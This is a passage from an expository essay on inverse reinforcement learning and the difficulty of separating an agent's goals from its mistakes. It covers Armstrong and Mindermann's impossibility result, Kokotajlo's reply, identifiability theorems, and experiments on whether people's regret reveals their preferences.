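The natural explanation, that she wants to be healthy, needs a more detailed planner, which follows her reward function in the morning but chooses the sweetest food in the evening whatever the reward. Her behaviour also fits the opposite explanation, in which she wants to be unhealthy, succeeds every evening by eating sweet food, and makes a mistake when she goes running.

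| Explanation | Run | Rest | Cake | Fruit | Performance regret per day | Best day by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Greedy planner, rewarded for what she does | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Run, cake |
| Greedy explanation, both signs reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | Rest, fruit |
| Values health, weak in the evening | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Run, fruit |
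| Values ill health, mistaken in the morning | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Rest, cake |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour. A friend who wanted to help her get what she values would need to know which is right, but watching her for longer wouldn't reveal it, because the last column already covers every day she could have.

In the earlier example of the man who walks to work, a free bus pass would help show whether he walked to save the fare, but only if he is competent enough to take the bus when that would serve his goals. The woman's friend could run similar experiments, such as moving the cake to the morning, but each result would add one more entry to her policy and could still be explained in all five ways.

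Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same format to people whose behaviour someone else has changed through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. One explanation is that the person is still rational but now wants something new. Another is that she wants what she always did, but her planner no longer chooses actions that serve it. The paperclip machine's switch to staples fits either explanation, although the machine changed itself.

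### How badly could a helper go wrong?

If the friend can't tell which reward function is right, she might look for a cautious plan that does reasonably well under all of them. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that such a plan can offer only limited protection. Whatever policy π the friend follows,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

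For every policy, there is some reward function under which its performance regret is at least half the worst that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof starts with the reward function *R* and the policy π′ that together produce the largest possible regret, *M*. Under *R*, the friend's plan falls short of the best policy by some amount. Under −*R*, π′ becomes the best policy, and the plan falls short by the difference in reward between the two. These shortfalls add up to *M*, so one of them must be at least *M*/2.

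In the running example, suppose scores range from −1 to 1 and the friend makes both of the day's decisions. A wrong decision lowers the score by at most 2, so the worst possible regret is 4 a day. If the friend tosses a coin each time, her expected loss is at most 1 per decision, or 2 a day, which is half the worst possible regret. If she favours either option, her expected loss is more than 2 a day under some reward function.

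A conference referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that they had added little to Everitt's theorem here, and urged them to emphasise their argument about simplicity more. The bound also concerns the worst case, so it would matter much less to someone with good reason to think the worst reward functions were unlikely.

### Is the natural explanation also the simplest?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, despite appearances, this rule doesn't favour the natural explanation over a planner that ignores its input.

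Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If (*p*, *R*) is the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour, running the planner *p* on the reward function *R* gives her policy. A few more symbols turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following the policy. So each of these degenerate explanations is only slightly more complex than the simplest one. They prove this for any programming language in which these conversions take few symbols.

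They also prove, for the same languages, that the natural explanation and its opposite have nearly the same length, because reversing both signs takes very little code. The proofs depend on the choice of language, since someone could invent one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the natural explanation and every rival takes millions of symbols. Defining what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

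Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the natural explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, but neither result shows this, and their arguments for it are informal. A full explanation of someone's behaviour has to specify how biased they are in each situation, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include that difference.

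People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people with the same evidence can reach different verdicts, those verdicts seem to depend on information that isn't in the behaviour. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one.

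The referee who mentioned Everitt's theorem had complained that an earlier draft assumed this claim without justifying it, but found the explanation in the reply convincing.

Other measures of complexity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent explanation stays near the minimum if running time counts as well as length, and that the two greedy explanations do too if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring only the reward function to be simple would still allow a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and requiring only the planner to be simple would still allow the greedy planner, which is very simple. An observer could insist that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex, but someone could still divide the complexity between them by explaining the woman's mornings with an indifferent planner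 and her evenings with a greedy one.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has argued, mainly against the conjecture, that simplicity may be enough after all. He grants that the natural explanation is complex, but says it should be compared with the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and it might be that program. A brain with goals and weaknesses produced the woman's policy, so the shortest way to write the policy down might be to describe those goals and weaknesses. The degenerate explanations would then contain the natural one plus a few symbols to disguise it, and a search for the shortest program would find the natural explanation first.

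He also argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would count equally against Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A physicist could propose a degenerate theory in which the universe began empty and has one law, which lists everything that will ever happen. This theory is barely longer than the shortest one that fits the evidence, yet nobody takes it as a reason to give up on Occam's razor in physics.

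Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, including the results of experiments they haven't run. The equivalent for an agent is to learn its policy. With unlimited data and computing power, a physicist would be finished, but someone observing an agent would still have to divide its policy into goals and mistakes. He develops the contrast in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Whether an engineer believes in the angels makes no practical difference, but which of two reward functions someone maximises can make an enormous difference, even if both predict the same human behaviour.

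A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of an observer who might conclude that a coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and drinks it because of some limitation. Another observer might conclude that people who have never tried heroin really want it, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that they are mistaken to abstain. Either conclusion can fit what people actually do if the observer assumes a suitable planner.

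Armstrong's second answer is that a program for the natural explanation must be longer than one for the policy alone, because it specifies both what the woman does and which of her actions are mistakes. The exception would be if there were a simple way to work out the mistakes from the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, because on his hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already contains the mistakes. Armstrong conceded that a simple method might exist, but counted the failure to find one as evidence against it.

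Kokotajlo's argument about the conjecture is the stronger one. Philosophers' failure to find a simple method is weak evidence, since they might equally have failed to find a complicated one. He also has a reasonable answer to the problem of opposites. If the natural explanation is the shortest, its opposite is slightly longer, so an observer looking for the shortest wouldn't choose the opposite. Even a small advantage can be enough. If an observer gives *R* weight *w* and −*R* a smaller weight *v*, the expected score of any plan is (*w* − *v*) times its score under *R*, so the best plan is the same as if *R* were certain. But nobody has shown that the correct explanation is the shorter of the two.

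Even if the shortest program describes the woman's brain perfectly, it may not identify her goals. It might contain a concern for health, a craving for sugar, and a rule for which one she acts on after a long day. The program wouldn't show whether the craving is one of her goals or something that gets in their way. Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly for this reason. He expects the best theories of the mind to have many components, with philosophical disputes about which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

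### Three easier ambiguities

Unknown rationality is easy to confuse with some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning that arise even if the agent plans perfectly. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh used the term "representational" for one of these, the harmless freedom to choose a reward function's scale and zero point.

An observer may also be unable to identify an agent's goals because it has seen the agent in too few environments. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view, or may be taking the shortest route. Amin and Singh showed that if the agent behaves optimally, an observer can resolve this by watching it in enough environments where its actions have different consequences. For example, the observer could close roads or open new ones until a driver who likes the view would take a different route from one who wants the shortest. Watching more environments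 doesn't help when the agent's rationality is unknown, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and still can't tell its goals from its mistakes.

An observer can also mistake an instrumental goal for a terminal one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. A utility function doesn't record which reason she has. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the same point about Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. A utility function can give both outcomes high scores, but it doesn't show that she values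 one for the sake of the other.

Marklund and colleagues show how much damage a small confusion can do. In their example, an agent moves between three states:

- A common state, with a reward of 0, where the agent usually gets stuck for a long time.
- An instrumental state, with a reward of −1, which it has to pass through.
- A terminal state, with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

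Suppose the large reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose an observer sees how keen people are to reach the instrumental state and wrongly gives it a reward of 5. Completing the cycle then appears to earn 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 5 per step. An agent that maximises this mistaken reward will stay there forever and lose 1 in true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result.

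People's choices can easily produce this mistake. Marklund and colleagues model someone who chooses between short sequences of events by adding the reward she gets during each sequence to the future reward she expects from where it ends. A common method of reward learning assumes that she counts only the reward during the sequence. They prove that if each sequence is a single step, and the comparisons connect all the states, an observer using this method will recover each state's long-run value instead of its reward. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst possible result once the large reward reaches a threshold slightly above 1.

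They caution that their theorem about severe consequences applies only to this example, and that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever a valuable state is hard to revisit and an intermediate state on the way to it is easy to stay in. The person in their model plans perfectly, so an observer who modelled her foresight correctly could avoid the error. The woman who eats cake poses a harder problem, because the observer doesn't know whether she has any foresight in the evening.

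### What recent results can recover

Researchers have recently worked out in more detail what an observer can recover if the agent's planner is known. The cleanest results are for noisy rationality. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem. If the observer knows how actions change the world and how much the agent discounts the future, behaviour fixes the reward function except for changes of the form

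$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the next one, β is the discount factor and Φ is any bounded function that gives each state a number. Such a change works like a deposit. If a café pays people 10 to come in and charges them 10 to leave, then, ignoring discounting, nobody who comes and goes is any richer. With discounting, the extra terms still cancel over time, leaving only Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. There, behaviour also leaves open the rewards in situations that never arise.

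Even this much freedom allows some uninformative reward functions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes one that gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This fits a noisily rational agent perfectly and resembles the degenerate reward for doing exactly what the agent does.

An observer can get a unique answer by adding information. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the observer knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state, and proves that the other rewards then follow from the agent's choices. If the observer guesses these anchor rewards wrongly, the resulting reward function will still reproduce the choices, so a good fit doesn't show that the guess was right.

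These results assume that mistakes are random. The woman's evening cake looks more like present bias, the habit of giving everything after the present too little weight. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove that the strength of this bias can't be read directly from choices, because once the observer sets the utility of one option to zero, each combination of a degree of present bias and an ordinary discount factor has exactly one utility function that fits the data.

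Suppose that cake gives the woman 3 units of pleasure now and does some harm tomorrow, and that she is indifferent between eating it and not. If she gives tomorrow full weight, the harm is 3 units, the same as the pleasure. If she gives it half weight, the harm is 6, and if she gives it a tenth, the harm is 30, ten times the pleasure.

Abbring and colleagues look for features of a situation that change an action's future consequences without changing how enjoyable it is now. A fitness test next week might be one for the woman, since it makes the later effects of eating cake worse but leaves the cake just as enjoyable. They show that with two restrictions of this kind, only a finite number of combinations of present bias and ordinary discounting can fit the agent's behaviour. This result assumes that the agent correctly foresees her own future bias. In practice the estimates are also imprecise,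 because the two factors have very similar effects on behaviour and it is mostly their product that can be estimated from the data.

One proposed test is whether people restrict their own future choices. If a woman asks her flatmate every morning to hide the cake, this suggests that she expects to be weak in the evening and wants to prevent it, but only if we trust her morning judgement more than her evening judgement. Someone who thought that cake was her real goal could call the morning request a fit of puritanism.

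*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers a language model's preferences in repeated games together with several possible flaws in how it plans: discounting the future, repeating earlier moves, looking only one step ahead, and occasional lapses. The method favours explanations that give the observed moves a higher probability, whether they attribute those moves to preferences or to flaws. This is sensible if the list of flaws is roughly right. But the list leaves out a planner that ignores its reward function and one that tries to minimise it, so the researchers have ruled out the degenerate explanations in advance.

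Beliefs cause similar trouble even when the agent maximises expected utility, as they did with the traveller who doubted the advertised odds. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that, with realistic amounts of data, choices under uncertainty do little to separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities. This is an empirical finding about one family of models, not an impossibility theorem. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that if the agent follows a different kind of model, an observer can separate the two completely. The observer first works out the utilities from choices among options whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, then learns the distribution of beliefs from choices between those options and bets.

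An observer might also settle for less than the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another with limited rationality. Exact recovery is often impossible, so the paper looks for a reward function that produces approximately the same responses. Even this can fail if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of policies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) aims to bound what an agent might do in new situations when an observer can only partly identify the agent's model of the world. Such a bound could help someone who has to live alongside the agent, but someone trying to help the agent couldn't use it to work out which of its actions were mistakes.

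*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions for the errors in the assumed planner that each of several popular models can tolerate. It concludes that ambiguity and error will never realistically disappear, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, because observed behaviour alone couldn't have led them to the same answer. They think it is too strong to assume that people are noisily rational, and too weak to assume only that the true explanation is simple. They hope that a few modest assumptions of intermediate strength, together with plenty of data, would be enough to tell goals from mistakes. One candidate is that the actions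 people regret tend to be mistakes.

An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a different Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in the hand. Perhaps she wants money and has calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those two cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks his confidence means he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same action.

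If Alice were a program, an observer could distinguish the two cases by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in when it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and stay in when it was below half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. With a human Alice, the observer would first have to find out which activity in her brain represents it.

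## Does regret show what an agent wanted?

If the actions people regret tend to be mistakes, regret could settle the case of the woman who runs every morning and eats cake every evening. Even years of watching her wouldn't separate the five explanations of her behaviour, but an honest report of how she feels about each action would. Suppose she is glad that she ran and wishes that she had eaten fruit. Those feelings fit only the explanation that she values health and is weak in the evening. If nothing mattered to her, she would have nothing to regret. If her reward came from doing exactly what she does, she would be glad of both the run and the cake, and with both signs reversed she would be sorry about both. If she valued ill health, she would be glad of the cake and sorry about the run.

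Stating regret is something she does, so it is part of her policy, and an observer can always find some planner and reward function that produce her words along with the running and the cake. The observer therefore has to assume that her regret is truthful, which Armstrong treats as a normative assumption. He adds that such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, so we can only ask whether the definition gives results we would accept.

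### A sword or a phone

In Armstrong's example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or a phone as a gift. She says that she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Let α be the extra reward she gets from having the sword instead of the phone. Her words may also bring rewards. Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" gives her an extra β + γ after the sword and an extra β + δ after the phone, where β is the same for both gifts, γ applies only after the sword, and δ applies only after the phone. Any of these numbers can be negative.

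Armstrong considers a fully rational planner, which always picks the best action, and a fully anti-rational one, which always picks the worst. If the speaker is rational, her words imply that β + γ > 0 and β + δ < 0. If she is anti-rational, they imply that β + γ < 0 and β + δ > 0. Neither pair of conditions involves α, because she doesn't choose the gift. α can therefore be positive or negative for either planner, which leaves four possible explanations of her words.

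| Planner | Gift she wants | What she is trying to do | Does she manage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | Tell the truth | Yes |
| Rational | Phone | Mislead | Yes |
| Anti-rational | Sword | Mislead | No |
| Anti-rational | Phone | Tell the truth | No |

If the observer assumes that her statements are truthful, α must be positive, which rules out both phone stories and means she wants the sword. But she could still be a bad liar who meant to hide this and revealed it by mistake.

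Armstrong then lets her do something that changes her chance of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and says she is happy when she does, she seems rational. If she tries to avoid it and then says she is happy to have it, she seems anti-rational. She now makes two decisions, though, and she might be good at getting gifts but hopeless at lying. A planner with such mixed abilities takes longer to describe, so an observer who prefers simple explanations has a reason to reject it.

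We couldn't use simplicity to choose between explanations before, because an explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple. Here the observer has already ruled out the opposite explanation, because it would make her statements false. If she keeps pursuing what she says she wants across many versions of the experiment, the simplest remaining explanation is that she is rational.

### Savage changes his mind

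The best-known case of a decision theorist regretting a choice is Leonard Savage's. The French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles, which Savage later set out as a lottery with 100 tickets. The prizes are in thousands of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

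Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These choices together violate the independence axiom, and no utility function over the prizes fits both. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the first choice requires 0.11*u*(500) > 0.10*u*(2,500), and the second requires the opposite.

When Savage laid the gambles out by ticket, he saw that the two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. If one of the first eleven tickets came up, both pairs gave him the same choice, between 500,000 dollars for certain and ten chances in eleven of 2,500,000. He decided he would rather have the certain money, and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) use his verdict as the epigraph to *When Choices Are Mistakes*. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", even though preferences are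 subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recalls a more everyday example from the same passage in Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and concludes that he was about to make a mistake.

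Savage's own revision is hard to interpret, because he had built a theory on the axiom he was breaking and so had a motive to side with it. He could also have made his choices consistent by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Itzhak Gilboa, whom Hammond quotes, defines behaviour as irrational for someone if, after seeing an analysis of her choices, she would have liked to choose differently. By this definition, someone who studies the table and still prefers gambles 1 and 4 has not behaved irrationally. To find out how many people would revise their choices as Savage did, economists have to show people their own inconsistencies.

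### Letting people revise their choices

In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, Nielsen explains that if someone picks apples over oranges, it sounds crazy for an economist to reply that the person actually likes oranges more. In her experiment with Rehbeck, participants could say this about their own choices.

The experiment had 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage, they looked at six rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity and independence, which the experimenters drew as patterns of coloured circles. For each rule, participants said whether they wanted it to make choices for them. If someone picked transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C for her, and the experimenters might pay her based on that choice. In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between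 lotteries that had produced many violations in earlier studies. In the third, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had picked. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

People might pick rules just to please the experimenters. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the example above. About 85% of participants picked each of the six real rules, and only about 10% picked each opposite. But people who had picked a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

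Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 participants. It tested only the independence axiom and its opposite. The table gives the results of both experiments.

| Conflicts with | Number | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
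| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

The laboratory results partly support Savage. When people resolved a conflict between a choice and one of the real rules, they usually changed the choice and kept the rule. They kept the opposite rules much less often. The results are weaker for independence, the axiom Savage himself had broken. In the laboratory, people left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Online, they changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite, so some of them may have been deferring to whatever rule they were shown.

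Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that online participants tend to pay less attention. They also gave these participants a ten-question test of whether they stop to question an obvious answer. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. These results don't suggest that careful thought leads people to the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck say they have not shown that violations are mistakes in general.

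Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a gentler method. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choice in several formats, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the probabilities already multiplied. When a student's answers differed, they showed the student both answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different answers. As a placebo, they also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed.

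Two to four weeks later, 237 of the participants came back for a second session. They revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the consistent ones, so the question alone didn't prompt them to change their answers. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

People can make their answers more consistent without getting closer to a settled preference. Benjamin and colleagues compared the two sessions to check for this. Before revision, 68.1% of choices in the second session matched those in the first, and after revision 72.2% did. The gain is statistically clear but small, given how much more consistent the answers became within each session.

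Participants selected "I made a mistake when I first chose" as their reason for 45.7% of the revisions, and for another 38.4% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms, because they think that working through the choices helped people understand their own preferences. They may be right, but the second answer, taken literally, describes a new preference, which is poor evidence of what someone wanted when she first chose.

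### Insincerity and bad luck

Armstrong points out that people don't always mean what they say about regret. Someone who receives a phone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say she is delighted, whether or not she is. The observer could assume that statements of regret are truthful only in some circumstances, but would then need a complicated account of which ones. An observer who allows complicated exceptions can no longer use simplicity to tell someone's values from her biases, so the old problem returns.

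Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine and assuming their answers are correct, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method also helps, because they might pay a participant according to her revised choices, so an insincere revision could leave her with a lottery she liked less. All of these remedies still require an assumption. For example, an observer who asks people whether their regret is genuine has to trust their answers. Armstrong also warns that regret needs balancing against other assumptions, because a helper that relied on it alone would try to minimise regret, and might do so by preventing people from hearing about the options they had missed.

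Sincere regret can also come from bad luck, as with the investor who made the best available bet and lost. Hammond distinguishes this from regret over mistakes the agent should have seen beforehand, such as overpaying for the radio. An observer can try to tell the two apart by asking the investor whether she would make the same bet again, knowing only what she knew then. She must be able to set the outcome aside, and the observer must also know what she believed, as with Romeo and the wasabi.

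Hammond proves that if an agent avoids predictable regrets of this kind in every possible sequence of decisions, its preferences must be complete and transitive and must satisfy the independence axiom. In Hammond's theory, the regrettable options in a set are the ones the agent wouldn't choose from it, so anyone who knows an agent's choices can work out its regrets, and vice versa. The theorem is therefore about which patterns of choice are consistent. It doesn't use felt regret as separate evidence for the axioms, and it doesn't show whether the people who kept their inconsistent choices felt any regret.

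People can also regret a choice that was neither mistaken nor unlucky. *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* (White, 2017) discusses the philosopher Carla Bagnoli's example of Jackie, who is equally talented at modern dance and architecture and finds them equally appealing. She becomes a dancer, stands by the decision, and is still sorry that she can't be an architect. An observer who inferred from her regret that she had chosen the wrong career would have drawn the opposite conclusion if she had become an architect and missed dancing. On Bagnoli's view, regret shows that someone values the option she gave up. That doesn't mean she values it more than the one she took.

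White argues that regret can nevertheless reveal values that the agent didn't know she had. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Mr Stevens refuses to consider a relationship with the housekeeper, Miss Kenton, because he thinks it improper. Years later, she admits that she has at times imagined sharing her life with him, and his heart breaks. His choices and his considered opinions had both suggested that his work was what mattered to him. White also considers someone who expects to regret a decision but doesn't, which suggests she cared less about the alternative than she had thought. Regret like Stevens's is good evidence that something matters to a person, but much weaker evidence of how she ranks it.

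### When avoiding regret is part of the goal

So far, this section has treated regret as a judgement about a choice already made. In 1982, David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed theories in which people foresee regret and choose to avoid it. In these theories, how much someone enjoys an outcome depends partly on what she would have got from the option she turned down.

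Suppose a stallholder can go to one of three fairs. Her takings depend on the weather, and sun, cloud and rain are equally likely.

| Fair | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £200 | £300 |
| B | £200 | £300 | £100 |
| C | £300 | £100 | £200 |

Each fair brings in £200 on average. Suppose also that missing out on £200 bothers her more than twice as much as missing out on £100. She chooses A over B, because with A she could miss out on £100 in sun or cloud, but with B she could miss out on £200 in rain. By the same reasoning, she chooses B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle like the snack buyer's, although the stallholder may know exactly what she is doing.

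On this account, an observer who treated the cycle as a mistake would be ignoring something she cares about. The observer could instead describe the options more finely, for example as "fair A when B was available", but this can make any behaviour consistent. Asking her to reconsider might help. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, participants' choices conflicted with transitivity in 41 cases. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 66% of these cases and dropped the rule in only 5%, so few participants seem to have wanted their cycles.

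Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, shows that anticipated regret can matter to someone without affecting what she picks from a given set of options. Consider a diner who books a table before she knows what she will feel like eating. There is an even chance that beef will be worth 4 to her and chicken 1, or that beef will be worth 2 and chicken 4. On average, beef is worth 3 and chicken 2.5. She has to order before she finds out, and if the other dish on the menu would have been better, she suffers regret equal to *K* times the difference. Sarver writes the value of a menu *A* as

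$$V(A) = \max_{p \in A} \mathbb{E}\left[\, u(p) - K\left(\max_{q \in A} u(q) - u(p)\right) \right],$$

where *u* is her taste on the night, *p* is the dish she orders and *q* ranges over all the dishes on the menu. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3 to her, because she has nothing to compare it with. If the restaurant also serves chicken, she still orders beef, but half the time she will wish that she had ordered chicken, by a margin of 2. Her expected regret is therefore *K*, and the menu is worth 3 − *K*.

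Her order reveals nothing about *K*, since she orders beef whatever *K* is. Her choice of restaurant is more informative. If *K* is above zero, she prefers the restaurant without chicken. If *K* is above 0.5, she even prefers a restaurant that serves only chicken, which is worth 2.5, to one that serves both.

However, even a complete record of which menus the diner prefers can't fully separate the strength of her regret from her uncertainty about her tastes. Suppose her *K* is 0.4, and compare her with a second diner who is surer of her tastes. Half the time, beef is worth 3 to the second diner and chicken 2.5. The rest of the time, her tastes vary exactly as the first diner's do. She is half as likely to order the wrong dish, but her *K* is 0.8, so a wrong order bothers her twice as much. Both diners value the two-dish menu at 2.6, and they agree about every other menu as well. Sarver proves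 that the strength of regret and uncertainty about one's tastes can trade off in this way.

A wish for fewer options might also come from temptation, as when someone avoids a restaurant because she doesn't trust herself with the dessert menu. In principle, an observer can tell temptation from regret by watching what she orders, because temptation can change what people pick from a menu, while regret doesn't in Sarver's model.

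In *Between Commitment and Flexibility*, Pennesi (2021) adds elation, the pleasure of finding that an alternative would have been worse. Pennesi shows how to measure regret and elation separately, even though regret makes people want fewer options and elation makes them want more. Suppose someone takes vaccine *a* rather than vaccine *b*, and the benefit of each depends on which of two equally likely situations arises. Vaccine *a* is worth 10 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and vaccine *b* is worth 0 in the first and 8 in the second.

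If the list also includes a vaccine worth −2 in the first situation and 8 in the second, she won't take it, since it is never better than *b*. It can't add to her regret, because the best she could have had in each situation is unchanged. But it gives her a worse outcome to have avoided in the first situation, so if she is glad to have it on the list, the reason must be elation. A vaccine worth 0 and 10 would increase only her regret. The method works because Pennesi assumes she evaluates options in exactly this way, and because her uncertainty is about events in the world, not her own future tastes.

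The choice-revision experiments may contain evidence of anticipated regret. When people reconsidered their choices in Benjamin and colleagues' study, they became more consistent with every axiom except one, which requires a participant to make the same investment choices for age 50 whether or not she also has to turn down a safe plan at age 35. Violations of that axiom went from 13.9% to 14.2%. Benjamin and colleagues called this exception "related to regret" in their 2020 abstract, but linked it more cautiously to a counterfactual reference point in the 2021 revision. They also tested one explanation, that giving up the safe plan makes people more willing to take risks later, and found about as many shifts towards caution as towards risk. Some participants may have cared about the plan they had turned down, but nobody has shown that they did.

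### Regret and the later self

Regret comes after a choice, by which time the person's values may have changed. White gives the example of someone who stays late at work to finish an article. The decision looks wise when it wins her a fellowship, but foolish later, when she realises how much it has weakened relationships she cared about. White suggests that this changeability may be a strength, because what people value changes too. But it also makes it harder for an observer to infer from her regret what she valued on the evening she stayed late.

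The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it", which is often sensible. Someone who doesn't feel like going for a run can remind herself that she will be glad afterwards. Her later view deserves some weight because she will have the same values and will know how the run went. But Harman argues that the reasoning can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable. A teenager who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now, or that she would be wrong to want to wait.

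R. Jay Wallace explains such cases with the idea of an "affirmation dynamic". As White describes it, our attachments help to make us who we are and can lead us to affirm unconditionally things that we would otherwise regret. The mother can't wish that she had waited without wishing away the child she loves. Her lack of regret shows how attached she is now, but it is weak evidence that she wanted a child so young, or that having one served the values she had at the time.

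The paperclip machine is an extreme case. It will be glad of its choice whether it takes option S and comes to want staples or takes option K and keeps wanting paperclips. Expecting to be glad therefore supports both options equally, and a lack of regret after S doesn't show that the machine wanted S. The mother's love at least grows out of knowing her child, whereas the machine's approval of staples is part of the option it chose. Regret would be more informative. If the machine switched to staples but still said it wished it had made paperclips, an observer would have some reason to doubt that the rewrite had worked.

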